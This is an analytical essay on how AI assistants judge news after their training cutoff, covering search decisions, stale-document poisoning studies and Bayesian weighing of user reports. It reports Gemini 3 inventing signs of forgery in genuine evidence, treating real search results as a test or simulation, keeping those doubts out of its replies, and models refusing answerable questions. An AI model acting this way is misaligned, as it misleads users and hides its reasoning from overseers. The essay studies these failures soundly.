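In step 2, the router has to judge whether the model's knowledge is out of date without knowing what has happened since training. Let p be the probability that an answer from memory would be wrong and a search would put it right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a search. Searching is worthwhile when:

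p × L > c

If a wrong answer is a hundred times worse than running a search (an invented ratio), the router should search whenever p is above 1%. Maduro had been president since 2013, so a router relying only on training data would put the chance that he had lost power in any given week well below 1%. But Wired's question mentioned his capture. Either the user was badly mistaken or there was news, and a search would have helped in both cases. When an assistant is about to tell a user that an event didn't happen, the disagreement is a good reason to search, and a router could treat it as one.

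Levante-EMV suggests that the free version of ChatGPT is more likely to skip the search to answer faster. Skipping searches would be a sensible way to save money, but the newspaper gives no evidence from OpenAI for its claim.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review understands this to mean that something about the wording or the circumstances led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from old data. A filter like that would work worst on days with startling news, when questions that would have looked like pranks or traps the day before, such as one about the Americans seizing a foreign president, are genuine. Nobody outside the company can check this explanation, and it doesn't obviously explain Perplexity's denial of Chuck Norris's death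 two months later, when the user had supplied several news reports.

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by writing a fixed rule for a topic. In July 2024, Microsoft was redirecting questions about the American election from its assistant Copilot to Bing search, a spokesperson told the NZ Herald. Copilot correctly answered direct questions about Joe Biden's withdrawal almost at once. In the first hour after the withdrawal, almost all the popular chatbots that reporters tested either denied it or declined to answer, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. But the rule was clumsy, since Copilot refused to say who was running for president. A rule like this also covers only the topics its developer thought of, and a developer can plan for a scheduled election more easily than for an unscheduled event such as the night raid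 on Caracas.

Wired advised users to remember that chatbots are likely to be stuck in the past. The Tow Center objected that this makes users responsible for a decision they can neither see nor control, and called the failure to search a product defect. That criticism applies most strongly to Perplexity, because it promised real-time content from the web. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would choose whether to search based on the question, but a plain question about that morning's news is among the easiest cases to decide.

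Even when a search runs, the model may read very little of what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this problem, in part by measuring the share of searches in which the model opens no page. The model then has only the extracts in the results list, which can break off before the sentence with the new fact. The researchers collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models they tested. The facts cover areas such as drug regulation, finance and sport. For 223 of them, the researchers saved a list of ten search results so that every model would start from the same evidence.

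They also asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 103 of the questions without search, and it got 24 (23%) right. Some changes are evidently easy to guess, but the model needed search for more than three-quarters of these questions.

### Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3

The best-known case of a model rejecting evidence comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces his account, which has two parts that retellings often conflate.

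Search was off in the first part of the exchange. Karpathy told Gemini 3 that it was 2025, but it insisted that it was 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). When he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of producing them with generative AI. It claimed that genuine Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

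Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Storyboard18 reports that the model apologised and remarked on what it had missed, including Nvidia's market value of 4.54 trillion dollars.

Gemini rejected the evidence when it came from the user but accepted similar evidence when it came from a search, so this was not a case of a model disbelieving its own search results. The distinction is partly reasonable, because a user chooses which articles to paste and could have forged them, while the results of a search that the model words itself are much harder to rig. But Gemini also claimed to have found proof of forgery in genuine material. There was no such proof, so Gemini must have invented it to fit its conclusion. The reasons an assistant lists for calling a screenshot fake therefore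 add very little support to the claim.

Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave a date in 2024, the model was following its instructions, and the exchange is weaker evidence about the version that Google released.

### Real results taken for fiction

An outdated prompt cannot explain what users saw after the release. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning before the answer, and in Blair's case the summary showed that Gemini had treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. It also included a note that the scores reported for GPT-5, a real model, could not be verified. The reply contained the edits she had asked for and no sign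 of these doubts.

Another user, Williawa, reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial share of sessions in the code editor Cursor, sometimes even after searching the web.

In February 2026, someone who uses several models at work published summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about some ordinary questions. The model had search results available. When asked who leads the American Department of War, it treated the results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. It then correctly answered Pete Hegseth. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

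When asked about Vance hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show, Gemini concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. It counted the correct date in its prompt as further evidence of this.

The user who published these summaries found the final answers nearly always reasonable, so the model's suspicions mainly wasted time and computing power. Such suspicions evidently did little to lower Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice test that Suzgun and colleagues ran the same month.

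An assistant's disbelief can affect its work even when the answer doesn't mention it. Blair's summary describes editing for flow, clarity and internal consistency, as one would edit a story. An editor who thinks the text is fiction has no reason to check whether its figures are true. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered treating the question as a request for predictions and extrapolating from what it found. A list made that way could mix real events with invented ones, and the user couldn't tell them apart.

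### Why a model would doubt a search engine

Users have proposed three causes: the model holds a fixed belief about the year, its training to resist planted instructions makes it distrust web pages, or it suspects it is being evaluated.

The belief about the year has the most evidence. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 already kept giving the year as 2024, and Gemini 3's reasoning repeatedly gives the date as its reason. Post-training may make the belief firmer. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that after the first stage of post-training, models declined to answer 54% of the study's prompts about recurring events such as the Olympics. When the models did answer, the implied years varied less than before and were closer to the cutoff. An assistant may therefore have a more definite, but still outdated, idea of the present than a base model does.

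On its own, though, a wrong belief about the year should give way to a page of results from 2026. It survives if the model has another way to explain them. Suppose that, before searching, a model in effect assigns these probabilities (all invented):

| Situation | Before the search | After results dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary conversation in 2024 | 94% | 0% |
| An ordinary conversation in 2026 | 1% | 17% |
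| A test or a story set in 2026 | 5% | 83% |

The search results rule out 2024, but they fit an ordinary conversation in 2026 and a test equally well. The odds between those two stay at one to five, so the chance of an ordinary conversation in 2026 is 1 / (1 + 5), or 17%. Ten more results or a date in the system prompt would not change that, because a good simulation would include them too. If the model instead started with a 50% chance of an ordinary conversation in 2026, and still 5% for a test, the results would raise the first chance to 91%. The model needs to expect that people will use it after its training ends, because every conversation with a real user takes place then.

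On this account, the belief about the year and the suspicion of being tested work together, and there is some evidence for the suspicion as well. Blair reports that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulation above 99%. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated between 10% and 65%. These numbers are weak evidence, since asking a model whether it is being tested encourages it to think so. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini often takes contrived scenarios for puzzles or simulations. But those scenarios were in fact contrived, and the researchers had no direct proof that seeing them this way caused the behaviour they saw.

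Blair also guesses that the suspicion comes from Gemini's training, though only Google could check this. Google may have trained the model so heavily on evaluations that it learned to treat every situation as one, and nobody removed the habit because it raised the model's test scores.

The idea about planted instructions has the least support. Attackers hide commands in web pages for assistants to obey, and developers train models to resist them. Models trained this way could learn to discount anything strange on a web page, including facts. The idea began as a remark in an online discussion, and nobody has tested it. It also doesn't fit Karpathy's exchange well, since Gemini accepted what it found on the web but not what the user told it.

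These reports all concern Gemini 3, so it is unclear whether Google's later models still reason this way. Google's guidance now includes an instruction about the current year, which suggests that the company saw a need for one. Anyone who can see the reasoning summaries could test this by asking a newer model about last week's news, with search on, and counting how often the summaries describe the results as fictional.

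### Outdated pages that override correct answers

A rule that the model must always believe its search results would have stopped Gemini's speculation, but it would also make the model believe outdated pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer.

They collected 317 cases in which official sources reversed a statement or recommendation, with 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In medicine, for example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart was still pumping normally, but the guidance has since changed. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for forty years.

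Each model first answered the question with no document. It then got the question again with a short statement of the old recommendation, taken from a real official source. The main measure counts only the questions that the model had answered correctly unaided:

poisoning rate = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document

A second model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

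When the outdated document came with its year and no instruction, it overturned 30% of the Llama model's correct answers and 37% of the Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the models knew raised the rates to 66% and 75%. With up-to-date documents, the models answered correctly in 97 to 100% of cases.

With the instruction, poisoning rates across four open models and all four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%. Rates were lowest for software, at 17% to 35%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

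The highest figures partly measure how well models follow instructions, because the prompt told them to prefer the document. In most conditions, the prompt also falsely introduced the old recommendation as the "most current" documentation, although this label made no detectable difference when the model was already told to follow the document. The 30% and 37% figures are a better guide to what happens when an assistant comes across an old page. However, they also come from tests with only one document, while a real search would usually return several that disagree.

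Ahmed and colleagues also report that models sometimes recognised a document as outdated or doubtful and followed it anyway. Gemini 3 Pro called its search results fictional but then answered from them correctly. A user could not have predicted the answer from the reasoning in either case.

An outdated page can easily lead an assistant to correct a user wrongly. For example, if a nurse mentions that the guidance on beta-blockers has changed, the assistant might search, find an old guideline and tell her that she is mistaken, with a link to an official source. Without the search, it might have agreed with her. The link makes the error harder to dispute than an answer from memory would be.

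### Why dates are not enough

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. For each of 50 reversals with a clear end date in official sources, they showed four models the same old document twice. One prompt gave a current date before the change, when the document still applied, and the other gave a date after it. Changing only the date made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

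Ahmed and colleagues take this to mean that the larger models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. That is a fair reading, but the models' weak response to dates alone is also partly reasonable. Most guidelines from 2015 still apply, and a reader who knew only a guideline's age could not tell whether it was one of the exceptions. Stating the end date, by contrast, nearly reveals the answer when there are only two options. The experiment shows that large models can apply an expiry date when given one, but web pages seldom include one.

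Ranking search results partly by date helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models sets of one current and two outdated documents and tested a program that ranked the documents by relevance and recency. With accurate dates, the program lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. With no dates, the gains were small, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

How much an assistant should trust search results therefore depends on how accurate its memory is. GPT-5.5 was right at least 92% of the time on these reversals without any document, while GPT-5.6 Luna was right 23% of the time on facts that had changed after its training. If 80% of the pages a search returns were up to date (an invented figure) and both models always followed them, each would be right about 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 would lose at least 12 percentage points on the reversals, and Luna would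 gain 57 on the newer facts.

Comparing a page's date with the model's effective cutoff for the subject is a better rule than "always trust the tool". If the page is newer than the cutoff, it may contain something the weights lack. If it is older, the weights may contain something the page lacks, and the page should not overturn a confident answer without further support. The rule depends on the model knowing its own cutoff. GPT-5.5, which reported a cutoff seventeen months too early, would have mistaken a page from the spring of 2025 for one newer than its training data.

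### Checking what a search returns

A publication date can be decisive in a dispute about whether an event happened, because a page can contradict a report of the event only if it was written after the event is supposed to have taken place. Neither Perplexity's statement that Maduro was president as of late 2025 nor any article about him from December could count against a capture on 3 January. Comparing the dates would have shown that the assistant had found nothing relevant yet.

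The date beside a search result can be older than the text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system for predicting events, whose builders had to keep later news out of its search results. They warn that the listed date is often the day a page first appeared, while live blogs and updated articles contain much newer material. They therefore hid the listed dates and had a model judge each result by its text. An assistant checking a user's news is trying to find newer material rather than exclude it, but it needs the same precaution. Otherwise, it may dismiss a live blog with this morning's reports because the blog began last week.

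Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when each source learned the fact independently. Twenty websites that reprint one agency's story count as a single source, because they all repeat any error the agency made. Schuster and colleagues found, using contradictory tables, that models are not good at discounting repetition. For the capture of a president, a statement from the government that carried it out and a report from journalists in Caracas would together be stronger evidence than one story reprinted however many times. For a software release, the package registry is enough.

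The wording of a search also affects which pages come back. A model that assumes it is 2024 may add "2024" to its query, get pages from that year and take them as confirmation. Using the year from the system prompt avoids this. A query can also assume the answer. If Perplexity had searched for a Chuck Norris death hoax, it would have found accurate articles about earlier false rumours and perhaps nothing about his actual death. Searching for "Chuck Norris March 2026" would have brought up reports of either a death or a hoax. None of the studies described here measured how much better wording helps, but failure to find relevant material was the most common error in Suzgun and colleagues' test.

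Even a well-worded search can find nothing about an event, especially in the first hour afterward, when few reports exist and search engines have not yet indexed them. An empty result is then almost no evidence of whether the user is right. The assistant can tell the user when the newest relevant page it found was written, and that it can neither confirm nor rule out anything that has happened since.

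## How much weight a user's report of a recent fact deserves

An assistant that cannot search, or whose search finds nothing, has to judge a user's report from what it already knows. The judgement depends on how likely the fact was to change after training ended, how often users report such a change when it hasn't happened, and how much harm would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly denying the report. Nobody has published these figures for a deployed assistant, but rough guesses are enough to show when denying the report makes sense.

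### How fast facts change

If a fact is equally likely to change in any month, the probability that it has changed since the cutoff is:

P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here t is the knowledge gap in years and λ is the rate of change, the average number of changes per year. If ministers stay in office for four years on average, λ is 1/4. The table applies the formula to a gap of 18 months, with assumed intervals between changes:

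| Fact | Average time between changes | λ | Chance of a change in 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a ministerial office | 4 years | 0.25 | 31% |
| Latest version of a program with yearly releases | 1 year | 1 | 78% |
| Price of a subscription | 6 months | 2 | 95% |
| Speed of light in a vacuum | Never changes | 0 | 0% |

An assistant should expect users to mention prices it doesn't recognise, but a user who reports a new speed of light is almost certainly mistaken.

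Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when a single atom will decay, but a large number of atoms decay at a steady rate. Samuel Arbesman compared knowledge to radioactivity in his book *The Half-life of Facts*, which The Marginalian (2012) quotes. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to saved web answers, to decide when they are too old to reuse. The half-life is the time in which half of a class of content changes, and it ranges from 30 seconds for real-time data to 22 days for "timeless" pages. These half-lives are far too short for the facts themselves. Eighteen months is about 25 half-lives of 22 days, so nearly every timeless page would have changed by then, though most of the facts on those pages would still be true.

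*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) provides a better estimate. It used 322 questions whose answers depend on the date, and 48% of the answers changed between 2018 and 2021. Solving the formula for λ gives 0.22, or one change every four and a half years, which is close to the figure assumed for ministers. The set contains only questions whose answers can change, so facts in general change much less often.

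Zhang and Choi also trained a small model to predict how long a fact would last. They then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the probability that the fact was still true. This roughly halved the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy in two systems, from 0.27 to 0.13 and from 0.43 to 0.24. A program can therefore usefully estimate which facts are out of date without having the facts that replaced them.

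A constant rate is only an approximation. If a company releases a new version every September, a new version within 18 months is practically certain, but a constant rate puts the chance at 78%. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) studied 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records and found that the longer a fact had already lasted, the less likely it was to change, except for chemotherapy drugs. Suppose facts of some kind follow this pattern and last four years on average (a Weibull distribution with an invented shape parameter of 0.5). The chance of a change within 18 months is then 58% for a fact that was new at the cutoff and 15% for one that had already lasted ten years. A constant rate gives 31% for both.

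The gap can also be longer than the stated cutoff suggests. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for people who test investment strategies on past data, found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell to the level of random guessing two and a half years before its stated cutoff. Adding that time to the 18-month gap raises the chance of a new minister from 31% to 63%.

### A worked example

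In a hypothetical example, Paul Horn is the transport minister according to an assistant's training data, but a user mentions that Maria Lind has replaced him.

1. Ministers serve four years on average and the gap is 1.5 years, so there is a 31% chance that Horn has been replaced.
2. At the cutoff, Lind had a one-in-five chance of being his successor. The probability that she is now minister is 0.31 × 0.2, or about 6%, before the user says anything.
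3. If Lind is minister, a user writing about the ministry mentions it with probability 0.5. If she isn't, a user claims that she is with probability 0.002, through a misreading, a faulty memory or a joke.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

P(Lind is minister | report) = (0.0625 × 0.5) / (0.0625 × 0.5 + 0.9375 × 0.002) = 0.94

One sentence from a user raises the probability from 6% to 94%, because users are 250 times as likely to write it when it's true as when it's false. The weight of the report depends only on this ratio. If a false rumour about Lind is spreading and the probability that a user writes the sentence when it's false rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to ten and the report is only 40% likely to be true.

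### What each mistake costs

How the assistant should reply also depends on the penalty for each outcome. The penalties are again assumptions, in arbitrary units: 5 for a wrong correction, 10 for a wrong acceptance, 1 for suspending judgement, and 0.2 for a search, assuming the search settles the matter.

Wrongly accepting the user's report does the most harm here because the user's letter may go to the wrong person, and because the user may count the assistant's agreement as a second source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how mistaking an assistant's echo for independent evidence misleads even a perfectly rational user. A wrong correction can waste the user's time, and Columbia Journalism Review argues that confident denials such as those about Venezuela may also persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

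If q is the probability that the report is true, the expected cost is 5q for a denial and 10(1 − q) for an acceptance. The two versions of the example give these costs:

| Reply | Report 94% likely to be true | Report 40% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Accept | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| Suspend judgement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Search first | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To minimise expected loss without search, the assistant should deny the report only when q is below 20% (where 5q is less than 1), accept it only when q is above 90%, and suspend judgement in between. It should therefore accept the report in the first version and suspend judgement in the second. If it can search, it should do so in both versions. It should skip the search only when q is below 4% or above 98%.

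The thresholds move with the stakes. In general, the lower one is the cost of suspending judgement divided by the cost of a wrong correction. The upper one is 1 minus the cost of suspending judgement divided by the cost of a wrong acceptance. In the following cases, suspending judgement still costs 1 and search is unavailable:

| Case | Cost of a wrong correction | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Deny if q is below | Accept if q is above |
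|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | 5 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| A draft that the user will check | 5 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| An article for publication | 5 | 50 | 20% | 98% |
| A drug recall | 500 | 50 | 0.2% | 98% |

Suspending judgement can also lead to a large loss, for instance when an automated agent has to act overnight with nobody to ask. If that loss is more than 3.3 in the minister example, suspending judgement is never the best choice, and the assistant should accept the report if q is above 67% and otherwise deny it.

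### Four positions

Deferring to the user is the simplest policy. The user lives in the period that the training data doesn't cover and rarely has a reason to lie about who runs a ministry. Some philosophers defend the more general view that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason to doubt it. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* traces this view to Thomas Reid in 1764. Changing an answer in response to a user also isn't always sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *BASIL* (2025) measures separately how far a user's opinion shifts a model's estimate and whether that shift moves the estimate further from what Bayes' rule supports.

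But deferring to the user works only when q is high. When q is 40%, the loss from accepting the report is six times the loss from suspending judgement. Li and colleagues found that many models already defer too readily.

Suspending judgement requires the fewest assumptions. Its penalty is 1 whatever the truth is, whereas the penalty can be 5 for a denial and 10 for an acceptance, so it suits an assistant that has no estimate of how common false reports are. Anthropic's rule of neither confirming nor denying such claims is an example of this approach.

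Assistants can overuse the warning that their knowledge may be out of date. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their date-dependent questions in 2023, it declined to answer 86% of them, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed. That was an early model, but developers may still be tempted to allow this behavior, because an assistant that always says it doesn't know is never wrong. Users also learn to skip a warning that appears in every reply.

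The case for checking first is the earlier rule that a search is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for searching. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should call tools, credits this principle to a 1966 work by Howard. In the minister example, the expected benefit is 0.57 or 1.0 and the penalty is 0.2.

This advantage shrinks quickly if search results are unreliable, as they often are. Suppose the assistant always believes its search and the search misleads it 10% of the time. At q = 94%, searching then has an expected loss of 0.73, which is higher than for accepting the report. At q = 40%, the expected loss is 1.0, the same as for suspending judgement. An assistant that weighed the results against the user's report would do better, but one that can't gains little from such an unreliable search engine.

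Assistants can also search too much. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly. Zhang and Choi tested a more selective system, which consulted an updated copy of Wikipedia only if its answer was at least 50% likely to have changed. It did so for 46% of questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 19.6% for a system that always consulted the copy. The difference is about three questions, so the rule reduced searches without meaningfully improving accuracy. An assistant following this rule alone would not look up the minister, because there is only a 31% chance that the minister has changed, even though the user has just named a successor.

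The last position is that an assistant should hold to its training until independent evidence appears. This resembles reductionism, the view that hearers need positive reasons to trust a speaker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* links to a worry about gullibility. Without that requirement, hearers could justifiably believe a random blogger. An assistant usually has as little information about its user as a reader has about that blogger. Models can also be very gullible. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the best of three models rejected 84% of false presuppositions, and Mistral went along with 92% of them.

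Relying on training data makes sense for claims about the period it covers. For later dates, the training data supports only a 69% chance that Horn is still minister, even before the user reports otherwise. A model's confidence can't make up for the lack of newer data. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, two Qwen models reported knowing roughly 70% of the facts but got only 36 to 37% right, where guessing would give 27%. The user's report comes from outside the training data, so an assistant that ignores it discards the only current information it has.

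### Hoaxes and surprising news

The main objection to giving users' reports this much weight is that false news and hoaxes are also presented as recent facts. Guo and colleagues found that a model with no factual basis for judging them can barely tell them from true news.

Hoaxes lower q, but seldom enough to justify a denial. In the minister example, q falls below 20% only if the probability of a false report exceeds 0.13, which is more than a quarter of the probability of a true one. A moderately common hoax is therefore a reason to suspend judgement or search. False reports will be more common where a user stands to gain from being believed, as when someone claims that a new law allows the assistant to give out information it would normally withhold.

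The assistant may still deny a report because it is surprising. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that testimony is weaker evidence the more unusual the event it describes. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits him with implicitly identifying what is now called the base rate fallacy. For example, if a genetic condition affects one person in a million, a positive result from even a very accurate test is probably a false alarm. But Millican uses the example of a newspaper reporting a prize draw to show that Hume's rule fails when a report can be wrong in several ways.

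Suppose a million people enter a lottery, and a newspaper that names the wrong winner once in 10,000 draws reports that Smith won. Before the report, Smith's chance of winning was one in a million, far lower than the chance of a misprint. The report is still 99.99% likely to be true, because a misprint could have named any of the losing entrants and would hardly ever have named Smith.

The same applies to ministers. A user might name an obscure politician whose chance of succeeding Horn was one in a thousand instead of one in five. Mistaken users would also be much less likely to name that politician. If the probability of this particular false report is 0.00001 instead of 0.002, the report is still 94% likely to be true.

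Hoaxes about famous people concentrate on a few names. A false report that Chuck Norris has died is much more likely than a false report that a little-known actor has. An assistant has reason to be careful about a report of Norris's death because there have been many earlier hoaxes, not because his death would be surprising.

A long gap will also contain some surprises. If 1,000 dramatic events each had a 1% chance of happening in the 18 months after the cutoff, about ten would happen. Users would mention those ten far more often than the other 990.

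Hume defended an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe that water could freeze. But in a footnote to *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he added that people in Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter and so "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Similarly, a model has no training data from the months after its cutoff, so it has no basis for certainty about what happened in them. The inference in the title of Goldberg's essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) works only for people who are still receiving news.

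The style of a claim may provide some evidence of whether it is true. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a lesson on persuasion techniques, with a reminder, and had it rate claims it had no factual basis to judge. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points, though the false claims were all machine-written. The same lesson did not significantly improve the average judgement of American adults in an experiment with 749 participants, but it helped with claims they found unfamiliar. It could help an assistant assess a forwarded post full of alarming language, but a user who writes "now that Lind is minister" isn't using any persuasion technique.

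### Asking whether something is true and asking for work

One user asks, "Is it true that Maria Lind is the new transport minister?" Another writes, "Draft a letter to Maria Lind, the new transport minister, about our bus route." The first user wants to know whether the claim is true and hasn't asserted it. A question is weaker evidence than a statement, because false rumours also make people ask. If users are ten times as likely to ask when the appointment is real as when it isn't, the probability that it is real is 40%, as in the rumour version of the example.

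The second user needs a letter. The assistant can write it using the name the user supplied and mention where the name came from, without judging whether it is correct. If suspending judgement in this way carries a penalty of only 0.3 instead of 1, it is the best reply without search for any q between 6% and 97%.

Models correct a false premise less often when it comes inside a task than when it stands alone. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented eight models with 300 false premises, first alone and then inside a task such as writing a document. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of them when they stood alone but only 10% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%. Part of the drop came from models following the task prompts, which discouraged unrequested comments. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small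 model, Minerva-7B, which made 18 errors on 25 facts when the prompt presupposed a falsehood and between one and four when it presented the same falsehood in other ways.

This silence is a fault when the model has good evidence that the premise is false. It does less harm when the premise is a recent appointment, because an objection based on old data is worth much less. Chen and colleagues' test set also shows how training against false premises could teach wrong corrections. It counts "GPT-6.5" and "Gemini 4.5" as nonexistent models, and a model that learns to deny them will be wrong if companies release products with those names.

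### Model replies

The wording matters as well as the decision. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with false statements from exam questions. When users asked for study material or academic papers, 29% of the replies mixed objections with agreement or praise. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies may leave a misconception in place. An assistant should therefore state plainly whether it has confirmed the claim, and do so only once. These replies use invented details:

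| Request | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that Maria Lind is the new transport minister?" | "Yes. The government announced on 3 March that she had replaced Paul Horn." | "I can't confirm it. Paul Horn was minister when my training data ended 18 months ago, and that may have changed. The ministry's website will have the current name." |
| "Draft a letter to Maria Lind, the new transport minister." | The letter, with no comment if the search confirms her appointment. | The letter, then: "I've used Lind's name and title as you gave them. Her appointment would be too recent for me to know about." |
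| "My blood pressure tablets have been recalled. Should I take tonight's dose?" | "The regulator recalled two batches on 2 October. Call your pharmacist before tonight's dose and read out the batch number on the box. Don't stop the medicine without their advice." | "I can't check current recalls, and I may not know about a recent one. Call your pharmacist before tonight's dose and read out the batch number on the box. Don't stop the medicine without their advice." |

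If a search about Lind finds only older pages, the assistant can tell the first user, "I found no report of this, but the newest page I found is from January." If a current page contradicts the user who wants the letter, the assistant should say so before the letter goes out: "The ministry's website, updated yesterday, still lists Paul Horn. Shall I address the letter to him?"

The recall needs more care because both mistakes can injure someone. A user may swallow a contaminated tablet if the assistant wrongly corrects them, or stop taking a medicine they need if it accepts their mistaken report. Given the harm assumed earlier for each mistake, the assistant should accept a report that is 94% likely to be true if it concerns a new minister, but not if it concerns a recall. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that gave health advice based on outdated, less protective thresholds without any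 sign of doubt.

Suspending judgement does little harm here only if the reply tells the user what to do next. "I don't know of any recall" would leave the user to decide alone and could easily be mistaken for a denial. The pharmacist can check the batch number the same day, and the advice to call is right whether or not the recall is real. The advice still holds if a search finds no recall, since the notice may be newer than the pages the search returned or may use another brand name.

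## What developers tell their assistants to do, and whether it works

Developers try to get replies like these partly through the system prompt, which they can rewrite without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and keeps the old versions online. Most of the versions in this table come from Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026):

| Prompt | Model | Cutoff given to the model | What to do with a claim about something later |
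|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would |
| 9 September 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Never call it unverified or a rumour; state the cutoff |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Discuss it without confirming or denying it |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Neither agree nor deny |
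| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | Avoid agreeing or denying, because Claude can't verify it with search off |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny what Claude can't verify without search |

### How the rule developed

The July 2024 prompt instructs Claude to answer as a highly informed person in April 2024 would "if they were talking to someone from the above date", meaning the current date. This gives the model the two dates it needs to work out how old its knowledge is, but the prompt doesn't cover how to respond when a user mentions news the model doesn't know. If a user had said on 22 July that Joe Biden had left the presidential race, Claude could have followed the prompt either by concluding that this had happened since April or by insisting that Biden was still the candidate.

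In September, Anthropic added that Claude should never call such news unverified or a rumour and should just state its cutoff. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. If he is right, Claude had been dismissing real news as rumour. But the new rule banned only certain descriptions, so a model could follow it and still tell the user the news was false. It also made Claude mention its cutoff every time, even when that didn't help the user.

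The October version, published two weeks before the American presidential election, fixed both problems. It also forbids Claude to imply that events after its cutoff are inaccurate or only alleged. If a user mentions such an event without asking about it, Claude can discuss it "as presented", without confirming or denying it or repeating the cutoff. This suits the user who wants a letter to Maria Lind. But an assistant that discusses the consequences of an invented event at length has in practice accepted it, even if it never says the event happened. Anthropic limits this risk by telling Claude not to speculate about current events and to refer people to better sources on important ones.

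Later versions are shorter. Taken literally, the wording for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would keep Claude neutral on a claim about events after its cutoff even when a search had confirmed it, because Claude can't verify any such claim without search. Anthropic presumably means that the rule applies when search is unavailable. The surrounding instructions fit that reading, because they have Claude point the person to web search instead of running one.

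### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only to events after the cutoff, so Claude must first decide whether an event is that recent. A user who writes "now that Lind is minister" gives no date. If Lind took office a month before the cutoff and the training data barely mentions it, the rule doesn't apply, and Claude may still deny that Lind is minister.

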